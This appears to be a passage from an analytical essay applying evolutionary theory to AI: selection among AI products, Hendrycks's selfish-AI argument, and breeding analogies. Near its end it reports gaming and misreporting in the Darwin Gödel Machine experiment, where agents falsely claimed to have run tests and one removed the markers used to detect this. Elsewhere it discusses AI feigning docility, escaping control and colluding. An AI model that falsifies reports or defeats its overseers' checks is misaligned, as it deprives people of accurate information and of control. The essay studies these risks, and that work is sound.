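A bottleneck also leaves cheats with no cooperators to exploit. A *Myxococcus* cheat can join cooperators as they gather to form spores, but in Rainey's pond each mat grows from a single cell. If that cell is a fast-dividing mutant that makes none of the glue that holds a mat together, the whole mat will consist of cells like it and soon fall apart.

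New mutants still arise as a body grows, but a separate germ line limits what they can gain. In mammals, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm separate from the rest early in the embryo's development. A mutant liver cell can divide rapidly, but its descendants normally die with the body. In a honey bee colony, the queen serves as the germ line. Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a germ line can begin as a lineage of cheats. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group sometimes also helped to found new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies.

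Genes within the germ line can compete as well. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, and meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an even chance of ending up in any given egg or sperm. A gene can then spread only by helping its carriers or their relatives to reproduce. The t haplotype, a block of linked genes in mice, biases these odds by disabling sperm that lack it. A male with one copy often passes it to more than 90% of his offspring, but inheriting two copies usually kills a mouse or makes a male sterile. Death and sterility also prevent genes elsewhere in the genome from being passed on, and those genes gain nothing from the biased odds, so selection favours any that make the odds even again.

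### Cell death and policing

Programmed cell death removes some dangerous cells before they can multiply. An animal cell with badly damaged DNA often kills itself. A protein called p53 helps trigger this, and about half of human tumours have mutations in the gene for it. Cell death can also help a group of cells reproduce. Snowflake yeast grows in branching clusters, and according to Rainey, the genes that control cell death also help branches break off and form new clusters.

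Insect colonies suppress competition by policing. In many species of ants, bees and wasps, workers cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers may eat these eggs or attack workers that are about to lay them. Biologists long explained this policing by relatedness. If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's relatedness is 0.375 to another worker's son and 0.25 to the queen's son, so kin selection alone would favour letting workers reproduce. If the queen has mated with more than two males in equal shares, many workers are only half-sisters, and a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons.

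Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this explanation with genetic data from 16 species of ants, 20 of bees and 14 of wasps. Workers were the mothers of fewer than 10% of the males in 72% of the species, and of more than half the males in only 10%. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, but in 30 of these they still produced fewer than 10% of the males. Across all 50 species, the workers' share did not rise with their relatedness to one another's sons.

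Hammond and Keller think harm to the colony explains much of the restraint. Workers that lay eggs spend less time collecting food and caring for the young, and the colony may end up with more male larvae than it can feed. The survey established who the males' mothers were, but not what stopped other workers from reproducing, so policing may not explain all of the restraint. The survey could also have missed a modest effect of relatedness. But *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* also found that relatedness could not be the whole explanation. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers in young colonies leave worker-laid eggs alone, while those in large colonies destroy them, though relatedness is the same in both.

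Policing does not always work. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports a species in which workers, not the queen, produce most of the males. In the better-known *Bombus terrestris*, the queen suppresses worker reproduction for most of the season, but near the end the queen and workers eat one another's eggs, and workers sometimes kill the queen. This fighting does little harm because the colony is already close to its end.

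### Cancer, and cancers that spread

Cancer begins when mutations let a cell keep dividing after it should stop. Human bodies usually prevent this for decades, but about one person in five develops cancer at some point, most often after their childbearing years. Selection for better defences is weak at that age, because a fatal tumour at 75 hardly changes how many descendants a person leaves.

Within the body, selection favours cells that divide faster or evade the immune system, even though the tumour will die if it kills its host. The host's death comes too late to prevent this selection, just as the bacterial cheats kept spreading until the population crashed. Tumours are rarely passed to offspring because their cells are not part of the germ line, although offspring may inherit a risk of cancer.

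A few cancers outlive the animal they began in because their cells move to other animals and grow there. The tumours of each such cancer all descend from the cells of one animal. One lineage has been passing between dogs, mainly during mating, for thousands of years. Tasmanian devils spread facial tumours by biting each other, and transmissible cancers have also arisen several times in clams, mussels and related shellfish. Rainey points out that these cancers have become evolving populations in their own right, with heritable variation and natural selection.

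Such cancers are very rare compared with the millions of ordinary cancers that appear each year and die with their hosts. To spread, a tumour has to escape the controls on cell division, reach another animal and survive an immune system that normally rejects foreign cells. A tumour that can do this is under the same selection as any other parasite. The dog tumour often shrinks without treatment, but the devils' tumours usually kill their hosts and have greatly reduced the devil population.

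### The proposal that humans and AI could become one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggested that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to another major transition, which they compare to the merger of an archaeon and a bacterium that produced complex cells. In the extreme case, people would supply reproduction, energy and bodies, while a decentralised AI coordinated their memory, behaviour and decisions. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the archaeon and the bacterium were reproducing independently before they merged, whereas people made AI.

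Rainey addresses that difference in a 2026 paper. He defines an autogenic transition as one in which something produced within a lineage becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring, so that selection acts on the combination. Most things that arise within a lineage do not lead to such a transition. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and tools and language change how people live without creating a new evolutionary individual. A transmissible cancer does become a separate population, but it remains harmful to its hosts.

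Rainey describes three routes by which AI might go further. On one, AI systems never reproduce but last a long time and improve through retraining, as large language models do today. They change which people do well, and institutions might make having children conditional on using a particular system. The human–AI combination would still have no offspring of its own, so he does not consider this a full transition.

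Another route starts with AI systems that copy themselves and evolve separately from people. These systems and people could become partners if each helped the other reproduce, as in many symbioses. If their interests diverged, the partnership would need policing, penalties or some way of choosing better partners.

In a third route, AI becomes part of a child's upbringing and passes from parents to children. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. His 2023 paper gives a simple version, in which the law requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Parents already do some of this when they hand down a phone with its apps and data.

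For selection to act on pairs of a human and an AI, a child would have to inherit both the parents' genes and an AI shaped by the parents' use of it, so that the combination that did well in the parents reappeared in their children more often than in strangers. Pairs would also have to differ in ways that affected how many descendant pairs they left. It wouldn't be enough for everybody to depend on AI, or for AI systems to improve over time.

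Commercial AI makes this hard to achieve. If a developer sends every family the same update, it may erase much of what distinguished one family's system from another's. Rainey makes the related point that the microbes living in and on people would evolve as a unit with their hosts if babies received all of them from their mothers and acquired none later. A system that downloads its improvements from a company does not meet the equivalent condition, because it acquires many of its traits later.

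It would also be slow. Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", which may be true of the legal arrangements but not of the evolution that follows. At the pace of human generations, the variant from section 1 with a 1% advantage would take almost 14,000 years to reach half the population. Developers would replace the AI many times during a single childhood. Much stronger selection would shorten the process, but even a handful of generations would take a century.

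Businesses could evolve faster. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. They could reproduce if an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, and someone could copy that system to a new site, where it would recruit new people. Competition would then favour the business–AI combinations that left the most successful copies. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines. Employees' welfare would affect which companies spread only if it affected the companies' success.

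### What happens to the parts

Parts that join a larger individual usually lose their independence. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* notes that units which come to depend on others for essential functions typically lose the ability to live without them. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, and the nucleus, which descends from the archaeon, controls the cell. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondria's position, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the combination of humans and AI regardless of where its parts came from.

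In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable and complex forms of life. But the stability of a whole is poor evidence that its parts do well. A healthy human body kills billions of its own cells every day. As far as anyone knows, cells have no interests for this to harm, but people have interests that becoming part of a stable whole could harm.

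### Proposals for restraining AI evolution

People could also try to suppress harmful competition politically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that, under certain conditions, only a single coordinating power could suppress it. He imagined future minds competing in an economy where play, art and perhaps consciousness use up resources without making anyone more productive. Minds that dropped these things would grow faster than those that kept them. People who valued them could keep them, but would make up a shrinking share of the population.

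Bostrom's remedy was to change what success depends on, for example by taxing the minds that had dropped these traits and subsidising those that kept them. A country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not. He concluded that the policy would need what he called a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a shared moral code that enforced itself.

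Hendrycks, whose main argument is that competition favours selfish AI, proposes a less centralised form of control. AI systems with different goals would band together, with human help, to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. He calls this alliance a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and models it on how groups of humans gang up on would-be tyrants.

Hendrycks himself has serious doubts about the Leviathan. It works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, and power often becomes concentrated. Its members could also collude against people. To prevent that, Hendrycks wants the AI systems to depend on humans, but he admits that people may have little to offer advanced AI. Unequal partnerships do exist in nature. For example, algae living inside corals provide them with up to 90% of the organic material they make, and get shelter and nutrients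 in return. Developers could build AI that needs people to function, but Hendrycks expects evolution eventually to produce systems that get around any dependence that makes them less competitive.

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that such proposals often treat as one. In an arms race, all sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to make a deal. But some agents might have what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, wanting only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. These agents do not regard a race as wasteful, so no deal would offer them a better outcome.

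Good values could put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, though people sometimes assume they don't, because an agent that has them can copy a ruthless rival's strategy and put the winnings to better use. Carlsmith imagines a locust-like agent that burns up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A rival that wanted to use the galaxy for something could not copy this without giving up what it was competing for. Refusing to lie or having to protect fragile human bodies could also be a disadvantage, even if engineers had learned to give AI whatever values they wanted.

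The remaining option is to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, but the prospect frightens him because the necessary controls could produce totalitarian rule or end experimentation and growth. He is also unsure that the controls could work, since selection acts at many levels and pushes agents towards valuing power for its own sake. He doubts that a world of locust-like agents would be entirely worthless, because they would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

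Cancer cells are a fair biological counterpart to Carlsmith's locusts. Nothing the body could give a tumour would make it stop growing, and the body's defences work by killing the cells or stopping them from dividing.

### Where the comparison with bodies fails

A body's cells share almost all their genes, and most can pass them on only when the body reproduces. Humans and AI have neither connection by default, because they share no genes and a company can run more copies of a model without any human reproducing.

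Competition among parts can be suppressed even when they don't share genes, as mitochondria show. But mitochondria cannot reproduce outside a cell, and even insect workers that restrain themselves when relatedness favours competing depend on their colony to raise the next generation. AI systems would be in a comparable position if they could spread only through households or businesses that failed when the people in them did badly. If copying needed only chips, electricity and repairs, AI systems would depend on people only partly and perhaps temporarily, as section 3 describes.

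The members of a Leviathan would also have more in common with the AI they policed than with the people they protected. If they were copies of the same model, kin selection might favour leniency towards one another. Unrelated systems would reduce that problem, though they could still collude if they all benefited.

A singleton would lack two advantages that bodies have. Animals evolved their defences against cancer over hundreds of millions of years, as those with weaker defences died young and the offspring of others took their place. There is only one human civilisation, so if its controls failed, there would be no better-defended civilisation to replace it. A body's defences also only need to last long enough for it to reproduce and raise its young. Its offspring then start again from a single cell, free of nearly all the mutant lineages that built up in their parents. A singleton would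 have to keep its controls working indefinitely without a fresh start. It could partly compensate through foresight, which evolution does not have, by looking for weaknesses and repairing them before they caused a disaster.

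## AI products selected by developers and customers

No overarching authority restrains AI today. Companies decide which models to train, release and retire, and customers decide which to use. Boudry and Friederich see this as a kind of breeding that can make AI docile, as it did many dogs. Hendrycks instead expects rivalry among these companies and customers to favour selfish AI.

### Hendrycks's argument

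Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers build unselfish agents, others will build agents that outcompete them.

AI development probably already meets Lewontin's conditions, as section 1 describes, and Hendrycks expects this to continue. Armies, companies and households want different things from AI, so developers will build many kinds of agent. Hendrycks defines inheritance broadly enough to include a model trained from scratch, if its developers reuse the architecture, data and training methods that worked last time. He illustrates differences in fitness with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites, and Microsoft issued the final version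 in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even through a rival's product.

But selection can act on AI without influencing it much, so the first premise needs further support. Hendrycks supports it with a story about delegation. A company starts by giving its AI detailed instructions for advertisements and checking the results. After a successful year, it asks for another campaign like the last one. Later it gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and people's intentions have less and less effect on which designs spread.

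The story also shows how selection could favour selfish traits. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A company will hesitate to switch off an AI that is deeply embedded in its daily operations. An AI that gains money or influence can use it to get itself adopted more widely.

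Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing how AI has changed since 1997, when the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. Developers did give up transparency for performance. But the argument depends on developers or their customers preferring systems that work against them, and this history doesn't show that they did.

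The argument also depends heavily on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes the second premise easier to defend but weakens the conclusion, because it would also cover tractors, which replaced farm workers and sold well but don't resist being switched off.

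### Cooperation that leaves people out

Natural selection also produces cooperation, so Hendrycks asks whether any of the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity means helping those who are likely to return the favour, or helping to earn a good reputation. It lasts only while both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks expects advanced AI to need very little from people and compares our position to that of ravens, with which humans rarely cooperate. Kin selection would favour AI systems being loyal to each other rather than to people. He points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not like AI to treat us as we treat cows. Group selection would favour mixed groups of humans and AI only if they did better than groups of AI alone. It can also make groups more hostile to each other, as in chimpanzees, which cooperate within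 their troop and attack outsiders.

Hendrycks argues that any tendency for more intelligent AI systems to be more moral would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths is good for people, and the systems choose to act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might replace people with machines that can experience more pleasure using the same space and energy.

Even if Hendrycks is right about all of this, people might still be able to breed AI systems for good behaviour, as they did with dogs. They made dogs gentle by letting gentle dogs reproduce, which required neither kinship with the dogs nor moral insight from them. Hendrycks replies that people often reward the wrong thing. He gives the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, then pushed several other children into the river and rescued them.

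### A model of competition between AI products

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a formal model instead of anecdotes. In the model he wanted, people would copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. They could also use contracts that reward an AI for doing what they want.

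A very small model can include both. Suppose that a restrained and an unrestrained version of a product compete. In each generation, meaning each round in which developers and customers choose what to copy, the unrestrained version grows by an extra fraction s. Someone then withdraws each unrestrained copy with probability d, because of a scandal, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained copies is therefore multiplied by (1 + s)(1 − d) every generation, and the unrestrained version spreads if

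(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1

With s = 0.05 and d = 0.03, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.0185 per generation and doubles in ln 2/ln 1.0185, or about 38 generations. Other values give very different results:

| Advantage s | Withdrawal probability d | Ratio multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.0185 | Doubles in 38 generations |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9975 | Halves in 277 generations |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.945 | Halves in 12 generations |
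| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.35 | Doubles in just over 2 generations |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | Halves in 14 generations |

In the last row, customers prefer restraint, as Cowen expects in many cases, so the restrained version spreads without anyone penalising the unrestrained one. When s is 0.05, the unrestrained version stops spreading once d exceeds s/(1 + s), or about 4.8%. If people notice only one in ten cases of misconduct, they have to withdraw the product in nearly half of the cases they notice to stop it spreading.

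Contracts would lower s by making misconduct unprofitable. Cowen says that if an AI cares only about its average reward and not about risk, a contract might in theory work as well as full control. If it dislikes risk, it will do less work than its employer wants but may still do a fair amount. This assumes that the AI values the reward and that the employer can judge the results. A system that only seems useful would be rewarded because its employer misjudged the results.

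The length of a generation matters as much here as in section 1. If customers choose between products every three months, 38 generations take nine and a half years. If a company runs a large pool of agents and replaces the least productive ones every day, 38 generations take just over five weeks.

Averages can also be misleading when one decision withdraws every copy at once. A variant with a 3% risk of complete withdrawal in each generation has only a 31% chance of lasting 38 generations. If it lasts, its ratio to the restrained version will have grown more than sixfold. Averaged over all outcomes, the ratio still doubles, but the variant usually disappears. Selection for unrestrained products is therefore more reliable when many companies sell them independently, or when rivals copy a withdrawn product's methods.

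Restrained products can also turn into unrestrained ones by accident. A model from the research group EleutherAI allows for this. It describes a race between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, in which humans and cooperative AI unintentionally produce some uncooperative AI, called leakage, as well as the technology for monitoring it. Leakage is easy to add to the smaller model. Let a fraction m of restrained copies become unrestrained in each generation, and write W for (1 + s)(1 − d). If W is less than 1 − m, the ratio settles at

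m/(1 − m − W)

With s = 0.05, d = 0.10 and 1% leakage, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained copies settles at about 0.22, so unrestrained copies make up about 18% of the total even though selection works against them. Cutting leakage to 0.1% reduces their share to about 2%. Better training can therefore matter a great deal even where companies are already good at withdrawing harmful products.

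### What would fix s and d

A developer could estimate s by giving comparable groups of customers versions of a product that differ only in restraint, then comparing how many stay, pay and recommend it. The estimate would probably vary by use, since a share-trading firm might value an agent that bends the rules and a hospital might avoid one.

Estimating d is harder. Records of withdrawn products can be used to estimate how often noticed misconduct leads to withdrawal, but not how much misconduct goes unnoticed. To measure that, independent auditors would have to examine a large random sample of products. The result in the table depends on whether the withdrawal rate is 3% or 5%, and estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 independent observations. There are only a few dozen leading AI models, and many of them share methods. So nobody can calculate whether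 restraint will win in the market as a whole, and confident forecasts in either direction rest on guesses about s and d.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o gives some idea of how developers and customers select AI products. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. People shared examples online, including one in which it praised a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

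OpenAI's explanation closely matches a worry Hendrycks expressed in 2023, that rewarding AI for answers people like could make it tell them what they want to hear. The company thought that adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the version anyway.

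In the model's terms, s was positive in the trials, and d was very high once millions of people could see the result. OpenAI withdrew every copy together, which is possible only when one company controls them all. The problem was also unusually easy to spot. A version that flattered people a little less might have kept the advantage without causing an outcry.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. These users valued GPT-4o's warmth, and their attachment brought it back into use, though they were not asking for the withdrawn April update. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers could choose it, so that figure doesn't measure how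 many people would have preferred it.

People copy AI systems that please them, as Cowen says, but a system can please people without making them better off. The difference between pleasing people and benefiting them is largest for products that affect how people judge their own lives.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a definition that includes breeding to show that selection will act on AI, but relies on examples of animals that no one bred, such as lions and cuckoos, to show that it will produce selfishness. In an appendix, he defends ignoring this difference, arguing that it matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial to predicting which traits will spread.

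Boudry and Friederich make this more precise with Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. He places a process on several scales rather than classifying it as Darwinian or not. These scales include how accurately traits are copied, how smoothly small changes alter fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Evolution in wild animals sits near the Darwinian end of most of them. Boudry and Friederich emphasise how far intelligent agents direct the process. A breeder who knows what to look for can decide what survives, even if variation is random.

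A clever AI might pretend to be docile so that its breeders keep it. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because a system would need a selfish motive before it had any reason to hide one. But hiding does not always require a motive. Ofria's programs, described in section 2, had none, yet they evolved to replicate slowly in his tests and quickly elsewhere.

Competition does not always make technology less safe. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety, investigate accidents thoroughly and lose customers after safety failures. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that competition would push operators to cut corners. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses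 than either technology, which makes its failures harder to foresee, and that engineers understand its inner workings much less well.

Another difference, which seems at least as important, is that an AI product may harm people who did not select it, whereas a plane crash kills passengers who chose the flight. A company whose agent deceives competitors' customers gets the profit but bears only a small part of the damage to public trust. This is the commons problem from section 4, and having intelligent selectors does not solve it. Liability laws can help by making the company pay for the harm, which lowers s, and by giving victims a way to have the product withdrawn, which raises d.

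A stronger argument is that people will at least avoid building AI that wants to destroy them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had argued that developers face strong pressure to make AI care about some people more than others, and that this could lead to conflict. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that developers should face even stronger pressure to avoid AI with any desire to destroy humanity. That is plausible, because almost no customer would want such a product. But this pressure offers less protection against smaller harms that many customers would tolerate, or against a danger that customers can't detect.

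### What selection acts on in machine learning

Boudry raises another objection in *What Does AI Want?*, quoting the engineer Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning "operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the model's errors or increases its reward. An animal's genes reach the next generation only if the animal or its relatives survive long enough to reproduce, but making the finished model harder to switch off does not help an adjustment last. Drexler adds that many AI products are loose collections of specialised models that run briefly for one task and then stop. Such a product may have no single, lasting agent that selection could make selfish.

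This is a strong objection to the idea that training by itself produces a survival instinct, but it has less force against selection in the market. If customers prefer a product, its developer will reuse its training methods and other companies will imitate them. The methods are then replicators, and the success of the whole product affects how often people copy them. GPT-4o's update directly connected training with market selection, since customers' ratings helped to set the model's parameters.

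But market selection can be slow. If companies release about three major models a year, a variant with a 5% advantage per release takes nearly five years to double its numbers relative to a rival's, even if nobody withdraws it. Selection among products is fast only if the advantage is large, or if people copy and discard agents much more often than they release new models.

### Domestication without human control

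Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject that criterion in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*. They define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that humans created, and call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself anywhere else.

One of their reasons is that people don't control most of the animals we call domestic. Between 76% and 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. A useful trait also doesn't prove that someone bred for it. Cereal crops have large grains, but an analysis of ancient grain suggests that the large size evolved because seedlings competed with one another in cultivated ground, not because farmers selected for yield. Chickens began as wild junglefowl attracted by rice farming, and more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate them.

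The two definitions often classify animals differently. Boudry and Friederich consider house cats only half domesticated, but Lord and colleagues place about 98% of them in domestic populations, because those populations depend on human settlements for food and protection. By their definition, body lice are also domestic because they need human clothing, and bed bugs probably are too. Horses are not, because they can sustain wild populations. Fur-farm foxes breed in captivity, but those that escape can thrive in the wild.

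Lord and colleagues' definition of domestication was written for living things, but it also clarifies the argument about AI. Every AI system now depends on an environment that people maintain. If one began copying itself across the internet without permission, it would be feral by Boudry and Friederich's standard but still domestic by Lord's, like a bed bug. Today's leading AI models are perhaps closer to what Lord and colleagues call captive populations, which need constant, direct care. Meat chickens, for example, have trouble reproducing unless people carefully manage their feeding.

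Calling AI domesticated does not imply that it is harmless. The term can mean that people control AI's reproduction, which implies that they influence which traits spread. It can also mean that AI depends on people, which implies only that it would die out without them.

### Correlated responses and the Russian foxes

Breeders can change traits they never intended to change. These correlated responses occur when the same genes affect two traits, or when the genes for the two lie close together and tend to pass to offspring together. Animal breeders predict the change in trait Y from selection on trait X with the formula

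change in Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

Here i measures how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average in trait X. The square of each h is the heritability of the corresponding trait, roughly the share of its variation that comes from genes passed on reliably. The genetic correlation between the traits is r (not relatedness here), and σ_Y is the standard deviation of trait Y.

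Suppose a breeder selects only for trait X and keeps the best 20% of animals, which makes the selection intensity, i, about 1.4. If both traits have a heritability of 0.25, so that each h is 0.5, and their genetic correlation, r, is 0.4, trait Y rises by 0.14 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations it has risen by 1.4 standard deviations, and the average animal exceeds about 92% of the original population in Y. If r were −0.4, Y would fall by the same amount, and if r were zero, it would not change.

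In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms in Russia, choosing only those least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. White patches, curly tails and other features common in dogs also appeared, though the breeders had not selected for them. Belyaev's successor Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that about 12% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes. Floppy ears were rare in both groups, at 0.23% of the tame foxes and 0.17% of the farm foxes.

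Critics doubt that selection for tameness caused these changes. Lord, Larson and two colleagues argued in 2019 that Belyaev's foxes descended from farm foxes in eastern Canada, some of which had been tame and spotted long before the experiment. The unusual features could then have come with the founding animals and become common by chance in a small population. Researchers on the Russian project rejected the comparison with the Canadian foxes. In their 2025 paper, Lord and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on whether domestic animals share any typical set of features.

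The dispute casts little doubt that selecting for docility made the foxes much more docile within a few decades. That result supports Boudry and Friederich. The side effects are far less certain, and none made the foxes harder to control.

### Breeding for intelligence

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeding AI for cognitive ability would have a more serious side effect, which is that it would also help systems escape control (see section 1). In the breeders' formula, they expect r to be positive when X is intelligence and Y is the ability to escape control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research contrasts breeding AI with farming, in which people selected for traits, such as milk yield, that do not affect human control over reproduction.

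In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any human but have become no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that greater ability in one area need not bring a desire for power, but they provide little evidence about the abilities that worry Müller and his co-authors, because a chess program can't write computer code, persuade its owner or understand what an off switch does. An AI agent that can run a company's computer systems already has many of the skills it would need to evade control there, whether or not it is inclined to use them. So selection for general ability may well make AI more able to escape without making it more likely to try.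 The danger then depends on how easily something else, such as a badly worded goal or a malicious user, could give it that inclination.

Müller and his co-authors also objected that developers are not the only selectors. A company may choose docile models, but social media platforms may then favour those that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those that get past security filters. Boudry replied that these selectors are still breeders. Dogs and crops came from thousands of separate breeders, many of whom had no plan, and the breeds developed in many different directions. He therefore thinks that having many breeders makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

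Whether separate developers and customers push AI products in the same direction depends on how much their wishes have in common. Early farmers in different parts of the world independently turned wild grasses into crops whose seeds stay on the stalk. They didn't need to intend this, because people who harvested by hand collected more of those seeds and later planted them. If most users want AI agents that finish the job without stopping to ask permission, developers and customers acting separately could similarly produce agents that rarely ask.

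Boudry accepts that breeding for attention can cause social harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He adds that the harm comes from human intentions such as making money, not from blind evolution. This makes the harm easier to prevent, because people can sue or regulate a company. But smokers' health had little influence on which cigarettes spread until governments and courts intervened. A market can therefore come close to being human-indifferent, in the sense of section 1, even though people make every decision in it.

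Both sides prefer having breeders to having none. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and his co-authors think catastrophe is less likely if people keep breeder-like control. They want that control to be centralised and complete, whereas Boudry is more comfortable with many separate breeders.

### Tests that see only behaviour

Breeders can select against a dangerous trait only if they can recognise it. As section 1 mentioned, Müller and colleagues doubt that tests of outward behaviour are enough. They also think that developers face a trade-off between usefulness and control, so keeping the safest candidates would mean giving up some usefulness.

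Rare failures are particularly hard to catch by watching what a system does. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every million uses. If testers try it 10,000 times, they have only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the public then uses it 100 million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on the situations where failure seems most likely, but they have to guess which situations those are.

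Boudry grants that testers see only outward behaviour, but replies that dog breeders had the same limitation for thousands of years and knew nothing about genes. He and Friederich acknowledge that plant breeders' ignorance sometimes led to accidents, such as poisonous potato varieties. But a hidden flaw in a dog starts with one animal, and its owner will probably discover it before the dog has many descendants. A company can run millions of copies of an AI model within days of releasing it, and any flaw in the model will be in every copy.

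The two sides also disagree about what to do while the risk remains uncertain. Müller and colleagues argue that if experts consider the collapse of society possible, governments should prepare for the worst outcome those experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

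Breeding by computer can also go wrong because the breeder relies on a score. In 2025 the computer scientist Jenny Zhang and her collaborators built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Each agent is a language model wrapped in ordinary software, and only the software changes. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent proposes a change to its own code, and the system tests the altered version on programming problems. If the new version still works, it joins the archive and can have offspring.

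After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems called SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. On another set, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 31%. Useful changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compares several possible solutions.

Some agents also reported running tests that they had not run. The researchers tried to select against this by rewarding agents that did it less. One agent kept making false reports but earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect them. The researchers discovered this because they kept a record of every change.

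Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the programming problems and so determined which agents had offspring. He is right that people directed the selection, and no agent could reproduce outside the experiment. Yet the population, though under complete human control, came to include an agent that defeated a safety measure, and this took a single experiment rather than thousands of generations. Selection favoured what the scoring program measured, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

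### When AI does the breeding

Boudry and Friederich wrote that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. Companies still don't develop models that way. AI now does much more of the work, but people still decide which models to train and release.

If AI systems took over those decisions, they would become the breeders. Boudry and Friederich argue that such evolution would not be blind, because an intelligent AI would choose its successors deliberately. They also suggest that natural selection may be becoming less important on Earth as intelligence grows, and ask why a superintelligent AI would leave its own development to such a clumsy process.

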